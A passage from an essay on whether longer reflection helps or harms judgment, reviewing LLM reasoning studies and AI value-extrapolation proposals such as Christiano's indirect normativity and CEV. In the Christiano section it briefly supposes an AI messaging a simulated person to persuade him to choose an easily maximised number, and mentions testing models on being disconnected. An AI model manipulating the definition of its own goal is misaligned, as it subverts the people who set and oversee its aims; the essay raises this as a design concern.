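The harm in the vehicle task is the most likely to have a structural cause. GPT-4o's earlier guesses and the feedback on them were all still in its context, so no information had been lost, and a licence plate is easy to put into words. The reasoning seems to have led it to favour the general rule and give too little weight to the answers it already had. This is more like the change in what the women choosing posters gave weight to than a loss of information. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*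 (2025) reports a similar effect in games with hidden rules. On one special rule in chess, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25%.

A preference for general rules is often sensible. If the vehicles had been new each time, memorized plates would have been useless and the rule would have been right about 80% of the time. The preference did harm here because the same ten vehicles kept coming back. GPT-4o treated real exceptions as noise, which is the reverse of overfitting. A person reflecting on her values could make the same mistake. If she cares more about her brother than about strangers and can find no principle behind this, she might give up that preference after a thousand years of looking for one.

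Liu and colleagues could remove the harm by telling the model outright to match licence plates. This took no extra memory or time, but whoever gave the instruction had to know already which approach was right. Nobody knows that in advance when the subject is a person's attachment to her brother.

### Losing a right answer

The six tasks compare reasoning with no reasoning, so they provide little evidence about the effects of longer reasoning. No published study seems to have run them on models from 2026. Other experiments do examine length. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of thought off after every step and forced the model to answer from what it had written so far. They call it harmful overthinking when the model would have been right at some step but ends up wrong.

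Among five models that reason about images, this happened on about 4% to 23% of questions, depending on the model and the test. In 4,842 such cases, most of the errors were faulty logic or a new misreading of the picture, and few were mistakes in calculation. Cutting the reasoning short saved a lot of text but didn't reduce the harm, which suggests that a simple rule to stop sooner may not be a good substitute for fatigue.

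The measure exaggerates the harm, however, because it picks the best stopping point with hindsight. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options and makes a fresh guess at each of four steps. The chance that at least one guess is right is

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68,

while the chance that the last one is right is 0.25. The measure would report harmful overthinking on 43% of questions, although the later steps made the model no worse than the first. This matters in practice, since *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found about three brief changes of answer per chain of thought on multiple-choice and numerical questions, each soon reversed.

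Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be most common on multiple-choice questions, yet they found more harm on questions without options (24% against 11%). That makes pure luck an unlikely explanation, though the two kinds of question may differ in other ways. Their results also show that, although long reasoning lost some right answers, the models usually did as well or better with their full reasoning than with none. R1-VL's score, for example, rose from 26.2% to 52.8% on a set of mathematical questions.

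Stronger models may lose fewer right answers when they reason for longer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on 77 questions from the American law school entrance exam. Extended reasoning corrected four of GPT-5's answers and six of Claude's, and never turned a right answer into a wrong one. But both models already got more than 90% right without it, so the questions may have been too easy to show any harm.

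*FutureSim* (2026) varied GPT-5.5's reasoning effort across five levels as it predicted world events. Accuracy improved up to the "high" level and then plateaued. At that level the model also looked up much more information, so some of the gain probably came from new evidence rather than from more reasoning.

But newer models can still fail as older ones did. *CCTU* (2026), a test of models that use software tools under strict constraints, found that reasoning did not help Claude Opus 4.6. In some models, extended reasoning increased confidence in a mistaken first solution, so they ignored feedback that should have corrected it. Tesser's participants also moved further toward their first impressions. Since a model has no obvious stake in the answer to a software query, a first answer may become entrenched even without such a stake.

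### Errors that vary and errors that stay

A thinker that has lost a right answer might recover it by starting again, if it doesn't make the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how often models repeat their mistakes. They asked models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini each question at least 30 times. They then divided each model's error into bias and variance, calculated across repeated attempts rather than different samples of evidence.

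Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that took longer reasoning. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but more of their error came from variance.

This doesn't show that extra time makes a thinker erratic, because the researchers didn't assign the length of each attempt. When they raised the reasoning budget, accuracy rose, and the share of variance fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget helps models backtrack and correct themselves.

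Averaging several attempts worked more reliably. With o4-mini, averaging *E* attempts divided the variance by about *E* but did not change the bias. Similarly, a gloomy person could not average out their gloom by imagining more broken promises. Hägele and colleagues warn that averaging is seldom possible for an AI acting in the world, because it can't undo its actions. But an AI could restart a simulated deliberation as many times as needed. Repeated attempts could therefore remove much of the variance, but not a bias such as the pull toward a general rule.

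### Right answers, values and training

Nearly all of these experiments depend on knowing the right answer. Without it, researchers can't tell whether reasoning overturned a correct answer or how much of an error is bias. Hägele and colleagues faced this problem when they asked open-ended questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They could measure how much the answers varied but not how accurate they were. The answers varied more on questions that took longer reasoning. The reasoning may have caused the variation, or contested questions may just produce both long reasoning and varied answers. An AI comparing several extrapolations of one person could likewise measure how much they differed but not how accurate they were.

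Models also differ from people in that their developers can change how they reason. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound. Its accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning got longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, accuracy instead rose with length, to a peak of about 77%. The harm from longer reasoning therefore depended on habits that training could replace, whereas a person who only gets more time keeps the habits she has.

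Training may also determine which way reasoning moves a judgment. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for several stereotypes, for example by having them pair words about careers and families with names such as Ben and Julia. A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, and 0 means no tendency either way. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.59 without reasoning and 0.18 with it. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also scored well below GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason by default. But reasoning made no significant difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3.

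Apsel and Jones tested whether reasoning frees a model from associations it never chose, using words such as "cause", which is neutral in itself but usually appears beside bad things. Reasoning did not weaken those associations. They suggest looking at how reasoning interacts with the training that developers use to make models behave well, which teaches models to avoid stereotypes but presumably doesn't cover the word "cause". If that is the explanation, reasoning let the models apply what their developers had already taught them about stereotypes, rather than discover for themselves that stereotypes are wrong. In that case, more reasoning would not have corrected a prejudice that the developers had overlooked.

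## Specifying extrapolation as added thinking time

The simplest way to specify an extrapolation is to name a person and a length of time, so that the AI acts on what the person would conclude after *N* more years of thought. This instruction doesn't mention anyone's values, but it is less neutral than it looks, because someone has to choose *N* and decide what condition the person is in during those years.

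### What *N* more years would mean

Suppose an AI is designed to act on whatever Fred would conclude about punishment after thinking for 1,000 more years. From year 200 to year 990 he favours mercy, but in the last decade he adopts a harsher view. The AI acts on the harsher view only because Fred holds it at year 1,000. If its designers had chosen 900 years, it would have acted on mercy.

Because *N* counts subjective years, running Fred faster spares him outside deadlines but doesn't reduce any harm that builds up as he thinks. If he drifts a little further each decade toward conclusions that suit him, the result includes a hundred decades of drift.

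The instruction also leaves open which of his limits Fred keeps. One way to carry it out is to simulate his brain as it is now. If the simulation is faithful, he gets tired, forgets things, struggles to put his reactions into words, and has to fit centuries of memories into a brain that evolved to hold decades of them. Another way is to predict what Fred would conclude if he were edited so that he never tired or forgot anything. The edit could also give him direct access to his reactions, so that he wouldn't have to put them into words. He would still keep whatever the editors didn't change, which would usually include his motives, the limited experience behind his judgments, and the influence of the order in which ideas occur to him.

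Editing Fred matters more than the choice between predicting and simulating him, because an accurate prediction of the unedited Fred includes his tiredness, and designers can edit a simulation too. Prediction has the advantage that it may not require anyone to live through the thousand years. But nobody has observed the edited Fred, so the AI can't check its prediction against anything he has done.

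Each edit is also a judgment about what matters. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) uses hunger as an example. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But people's sympathy for those who suffer may depend on being able to suffer themselves, so removing hunger could weaken that sympathy. A compromise would be to let the simulated person get hungry but make no decisions until they have eaten. After centuries of thought, these three versions of one person might have quite different values.

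### A model of the best stopping time

An invented model shows how the choice of *N* depends on the causes of harm. Let *t* be the number of subjective years of thought, and let the quality of a judgment be

*Q*(*t*) = 100(1 − e^(−*t*)) − *dt*.

Zero is the quality of the judgment before any further thought. The first part of the formula is the benefit of thinking, which reaches 63 points after one year and 95 after three, then creeps toward 100. The second part is the harm, which grows by *d* points a year. More thought helps as long as the benefit of another year, at a rate of 100e^(−*t*), is greater than *d*. The two are equal at

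*t*\* = ln(100/*d*),

which is the best time to stop.

| Harm per year *d* | Best stopping time | Quality at that time | Quality after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 years | 48 | −19,900 |
| 5 | 3.0 years | 80 | −4,900 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 99 | 0 |
| 0 | never | approaches 100 | 100 |

Suppose that of the 20 points in the first row, 12 come from forgetting, 3 from fatigue and 5 from motivated drift. An idealization that removes forgetting and fatigue lowers *d* to 5. This raises the best achievable quality from 48 to 80 but postpones the best stopping time by only 1.4 years. Even if *d* were 0.1 points a year, a thousand years of thought would cancel everything the thinker gained. The stopping point disappears only if the idealization removes every cause of harm. For the best stopping time to be a thousand years, *d* would have to be about 100e^(−1000), which has more than 430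 zeros after the decimal point.

Greater ability instead means that a thinker should stop sooner. If a better brain makes the benefit arrive twice as fast, so that the first part becomes 100(1 − e^(−2*t*)), the best stopping time at *d* = 5 falls from 3.0 years to 1.8, and the quality rises from 80 to 88. In this model, an instruction that gives people both a better brain and a great deal of extra time would waste much of the gain from the better brain.

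These figures depend heavily on the shape of the curves. If the benefit were 100*t*/(1 + *t*), which levels off more slowly, the best stopping time at *d* = 0.1 would be about 31 years instead of 7. The harm might also level off, as attitude change apparently did in people who analysed their reasons repeatedly. If the harm rises toward 10 points at the same pace as the benefit rises toward 100, quality is 90(1 − e^(−*t*)), which never falls. A best stopping point exists when each extra year eventually brings almost no benefit but still does some harm.

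To estimate *d*, researchers would first need a standard of quality for values, and none of the four standards used in experiments would do. They would also have to assign people different lengths of thought and keep them thinking for years, because short experiments can't replace long ones. A year contains about 175,000 three-minute periods, so a harm of 5 points a year would amount to only 0.00003 points in the three minutes that Nieuwenstein and colleagues gave their students. Their finding of no detectable harm is therefore compatible with any value of *d* in the table. A harm detected in a short experiment couldn't be scaled up to a year either. A loss of one point in three minutes would come to 175,000 points in a year at the same rate, so the loss would have to slow down at some point, and an experiment lasting minutes can't show when.

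Researchers would also need to know how the causes affect one another. In the model, *d* is a sum, so removing fatigue subtracts three points and changes nothing else. But fatigue also makes people stop deliberating, and difficulty recalling arguments can make them doubt a conclusion. Removing either could increase the harm from the remaining causes.

### A simulated thinker with an unlimited computer

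The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, left the stopping time to the thinker. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a method of finding out what is valuable instead of a list of values. *Indirect decision theory*, a page on Arbital, describes the idea by defining the value of a possible world as how good a person would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. Christiano tried to define the reflection precisely enough to serve as an AI's goal. The proposal has four steps:

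1. Researchers collect brain scans of one person, and the definition picks out a mathematical model that accounts for them. This model stands in for the person.
2. The definition connects the model to an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory.
3. The simulated person thinks for as long as he likes, runs any programs he wants and finally produces a number. He can use the computer to work out what the AI is doing in the real world, and base the number on that.
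4. The AI acts so as to make the number as high as possible.

The AI doesn't have to carry out the second and third steps. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to define and very hard to compute. People still know that this number is enormous. In the same way, an AI might know that the simulated person would give a low number to a world full of torture, without knowing what else he would decide.

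Christiano announced the proposal on LessWrong in *formalizing value extrapolation* and answered some of the readers' objections. One reader imagined spending a lifetime in a box with a moral question, and expected to become resentful, suffer from mental illness after the first ten years, and perhaps give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with an unlimited computer would probably begin by making himself a very pleasant place to work, and could also create a community to work with from copies of himself, simulations of other people, or people who grew up in simulated worlds like Earth.

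The person might also accidentally start a program that never finishes, and so never produce a number. To prevent this, the definition could interrupt any program that runs for more than, say, a million years. Christiano did not want to keep such a limit permanently, because the person might eventually need longer calculations, and no safeguard can stop every endless program while letting every finite one finish. A reader also suggested giving the simulated person no messages from the AI, which might otherwise try to persuade him to choose a number that was easy to raise.

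These protections work only if the person uses his first days well. He has to build a world from nothing, and readers worried that small early choices could greatly affect everything that followed. He might create an attractive companion and lose interest in the problem, or use the computer to give himself constant pleasure. He would also have to keep both his own values and those of the society he organized from drifting, which one reader considered far too hard for one person. If he concluded that he should care mainly about himself, he might direct the AI to benefit the simulated people and neglect the real ones. Christiano himself pointed out that anyone who found himself with an infinitely powerful computer would realize that he was hypothetical, and might then change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

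It is also uncertain how much an AI could work out about the person. One reader imagined replacing the brain scans in the definition with a short scrambled code that only a computer with unlimited power could turn back into the scans. People would still expect the person to disapprove of torture, but an AI that had only the definition couldn't conclude this. Christiano answered that the AI could use what people already understand about one another, or ask them. The reader doubted that an early AI could do this, even with the original scans. Another worry was that the AI might have to run the simulation after all, and use up the universe's resources before it learned what people value.

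The proposal protects the thinker well against loneliness, boredom and lack of computing power, which are removable limits. It includes no specific safeguards against motivated drift or value instability. The simulated person could guard against these with the designs described below, since he can run any number of copies of himself. But he would be choosing among those designs with an ordinary human mind, at the start, when he knows least about the task. Christiano said that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but he thought a precise definition was useful because it allowed precise objections.

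### Distance, muddle and spread

CEV deals with unreliable results mainly by limiting what the AI may do with them. Yudkowsky defines three quantities for this purpose, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace with something better:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable or random the result is. If someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on facts the AI can't work out, her volition about bananas is spread.
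- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. A person who wouldn't want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't, is muddled.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree. At a long distance she would find it incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.

All three weaken the extrapolation's influence on the AI, but they weaken its support for an action faster than its objections to one, because preventing one specific thing needs less agreement than steering humanity toward one specific future. Yudkowsky imagines that our very distant future selves have an 80% probability of attaching enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. This may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing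 cheesecakes.

Where humanity's decisions are unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If spread and muddle become too great, it should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".

Measuring spread is a good way to detect value instability. Two simulations of the woman who draws coloured balls for loyalty and honesty would settle on different weights, and the AI would see the difference. Motivated drift is harder to detect. If every simulation of Fred ends up excusing the same killing, the result has no spread, and if the excuse is tidy enough, it has no muddle either. Only distance could reveal the problem, because today's Fred would object to the conclusion. But distance also grows when people learn something. Yudkowsky wants CEV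 to look far enough ahead to find a common present-day practice that would later horrify us as slavery does now, and he expects some such discoveries to surprise us.

The greater weight on "no" fits that purpose, because such a discovery is a prohibition. It would also limit the damage from a strange new enthusiasm. It gives less protection against a prohibition that results from overthinking, such as the ruminating man's conclusion that nobody should make promises. He could not impose it alone, because CEV requires agreement among many people. Banning promises would also take more agreement than preventing a single disaster, because it would close off a large part of the future. But if long rumination pushed most people toward the same gloomy conclusion, the rule would make that conclusion easier to act on than an equally distant hopeful one.

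The rule may not apply when it is needed most. Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky suggests that his rules about agreement and influence might not belong in the first version of CEV, whose main task is to find out what people would want in its place. He worries that a first version full of compromises would be hard to replace, and he wants a sufficiently strong agreement to be able to rewrite it completely. Replacing CEV is the largest change the extrapolation could approve, so without the extra caution, the most important decision would be less protected than a minor one about cheesecake. The requirement to fail safely seems to remain, because he still expects the attempt to end early and harmlessly if the AI finds that it can't predict people's moral judgments.

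### Small steps

Designers could also prevent some distortions by changing how the thinking proceeds, for example by replacing the single long period with many short ones. A person thinks for a month and then chooses one improvement to her situation, such as more sleep, a better memory or a library. The improved person thinks for another month, checks whether the change was a good idea and chooses another. Each version of the person has to endorse the next one.

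The early steps are the most convincing. Nearly everyone would trust themselves more if they were safe, rested and free from competitive pressure, and would trust that version to choose the next improvement. After a few such steps the obvious problems are gone, and the person has to decide harder questions, such as whether to become less angry or to value consistency more. Even an early step can change the relative strength of her desires. A month of quiet, for instance, may make her want a contemplative life more and adventure less.

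She could endorse every step and still reject the overall change. Suppose her view on whether loyalty can excuse a lie is rated from 0 to 100, and each version of her accepts any successor within one point of itself. After 100 steps, the view could have moved from one end of the scale to the other, although no version agreed to a change of more than one point. Giving the original person a veto over the final result would bring back the problem of distance, because she would be judging a long argument that she hasn't followed.

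Adding supervisors to each step raises the question of who supervises them. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years and take no step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of their own. He sees no reason to prefer this to a hundred copies or a billion years, and any check he adds might contain a mistake. An AI with limited resources can stop adding checks when they no longer seem worth running. This practical cut-off is harder to justify if the result of the process is supposed to define what is valuable.

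One version of the small-steps design uses people in the real world. Each person, protected by her AI, says what she wants to happen or passes the question to her own slightly later self. Everyone involved lives an ordinary life, so nobody has to reason from inside a strange hypothetical world. The AI would still have to predict what people would say in futures it considers unlikely, which may be difficult. A later self might also notice a mistake in the early deliberation and keep quiet about it, because undoing it would mean her own life never happened.

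### Restarting from a rested state

The AI could restore a rested and untroubled copy of a person at the start of each week, instead of letting one person think for a thousand years. Fatigue would never last more than a week, and neither would rumination, unless she had reason to ruminate at the start. She would also approach each question without the opinions she had formed on the previous one.

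Philosophers have considered something similar as a way to find out which life would be best for a person. An ideal adviser, meaning an improved version of that person, would have to know what it is like to live each possible life, but living one would affect how the adviser experienced the next. In the 1990s, Sobel and Connie Rosati both discussed an adviser who lives one life, forgets it, lives another from the same starting point, and recovers all the memories at the end.

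Both doubted that this would give the adviser a single point of view from which to compare the lives. Suppose she spends one life as a nun and another as a trader in a large bank. As a nun she finds excitement shallow, and as a trader she finds quiet dull. When both sets of memories return, she remembers each life together with the standards that made it seem good, and she still has to decide which standards to use. Forgetting the first life kept it from influencing the second, but it can't help with the final comparison, which requires all her memories.

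Restarts have the same drawback in moral reasoning. If the woman forgets everything each week, she can never complete a line of thought that takes longer than a week. If she gets her memories back at the end, she has to assess a thousand years of material in one sitting, and the order in which she reviews it may influence her judgment.

### Stopping when conclusions settle

A rule could also let the thinking continue until the conclusions stop changing, so that nobody would have to choose *N*. For example, the AI might stop when Fred's opinions have changed by less than some small amount over the last fifty years. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* says it is plausible that a simulated person's moral philosophy would eventually settle, but that this may depend on details of the simulation, such as whether events periodically test his opinions.

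If the harm is continuing drift, Fred's opinions keep changing and the rule never stops him. If the harm levels off, the rule stops him only after the damage is done. His opinions may also stop changing for reasons unrelated to whether they are right. Chance may have fixed them, as it did for the woman with the urn, or he may have stopped meeting anyone who disagrees with him.

The rule can also stop him too early. Someone chipping away at a question, as Yudkowsky puts it, can go for years without changing his mind. Fifty years without a change of mind could mean that the inquiry is finished or that it is about to succeed.

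The rule works better with several runs. If ten simulations of Fred start with different books and companions and settle on the same conclusion, their agreement is unlikely to be chance. Exposing each settled Fred to the best arguments against his view could also help. But if all ten share a motive, they may settle on the same mistake and resist the same arguments.

### Averaging many short runs

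Another design runs many copies briefly, stopping each before much harm has built up, and combines their answers. In the stopping-time model with *d* = 20, an AI could run 100 copies for 1.6 years each, for a total of 160 years of thought, without any copy going past the best stopping point.

Combining the answers removes only the errors that differ between copies. Suppose the error in one copy's answer has variance *s*², and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* answers contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each divided by *n*², so the variance of its error is

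[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[(1 − *r*)/*n* + *r*].

With *r* = 0.3, averaging helps a good deal at first and then hardly at all.

| Number of copies | Variance if errors are independent | Variance if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *s*² | *s*² |
| 10 | 0.1*s*² | 0.37*s*² |
| 100 | 0.01*s*² | 0.307*s*² |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001*s*² | 0.3*s*² |

A hundred copies with correlated errors are worth only a little more than three with independent errors, and no number of correlated copies is worth four. Copies of one person are likely to share her temperament, her motives and whatever she had been reading just before the scan. Giving each copy different books and companions would reduce *r*, and including other people would reduce it further. CEV already extrapolates all of humanity, so its errors should be less correlated than those of a hundred copies of Fred, except for the errors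 that come from being human.

Averaging also works better for some questions than others. If the copies give different weights to loyalty, the AI can take the mean. But if half of them conclude that the dead have rights and half that they don't, none of them holds the average view, and the AI has to take a vote or act only on what they all agree on.

The largest drawback is that no copy gets further than a person can in 1.6 years, and averaging a hundred unfinished arguments doesn't produce a finished one. Weekly restarts have the same problem, and the obvious remedy for both is to let the copies leave notes for one another.

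### Notes that carry a mistake forward

With notes, each copy could read a page from its predecessor, think for an hour and write a page for its successor. One argument that such a chain would be safe is that an ordinary page of text almost never corrupts anyone's values within an hour. If the first page is ordinary, the first copy remains sound and writes a sound page, so the second copy remains sound too, and so on down the chain.

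The argument fails if one copy writes down a persuasive but mistaken idea, the next copy finds it convincing, and later copies build on it without remembering any doubts their predecessors had. A chain of one-hour copies lasting a thousand years would contain almost 8.8 million of them. If such mistakes were permanent, keeping the total risk below 1% would require a risk of no more than about one in 870 million per copy.

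The AI could run many separate chains and compare them, which would expose mistakes that arise by chance. But a person may have a weakness for a particular bad argument, or spending an hour in an unfamiliar room with a page of instructions may make her prone to one. The argument would then eventually appear in most of the chains, and their agreement would look like evidence that its conclusion is correct.

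After the first step, the pages are no longer ordinary either, because they contain what survived many rounds of writing for the same reader. A page can survive because it is true or because she finds it hard to resist. People outside could also misuse the system by asking a series of harmless-looking questions and using the answers to write a page that would change her values.

A chain of copies that passes on good notes is in effect one long deliberation by a forgetful person with a diary. Each copy is rested, so the chain avoids fatigue. But drift can still build up in the ideas in the notes over the full thousand years, even though no copy thinks for more than an hour. If the notes contain only facts and calculations that the next copy can check, they carry less drift, but they leave out the half-formed moral ideas that the deliberation was meant to develop.
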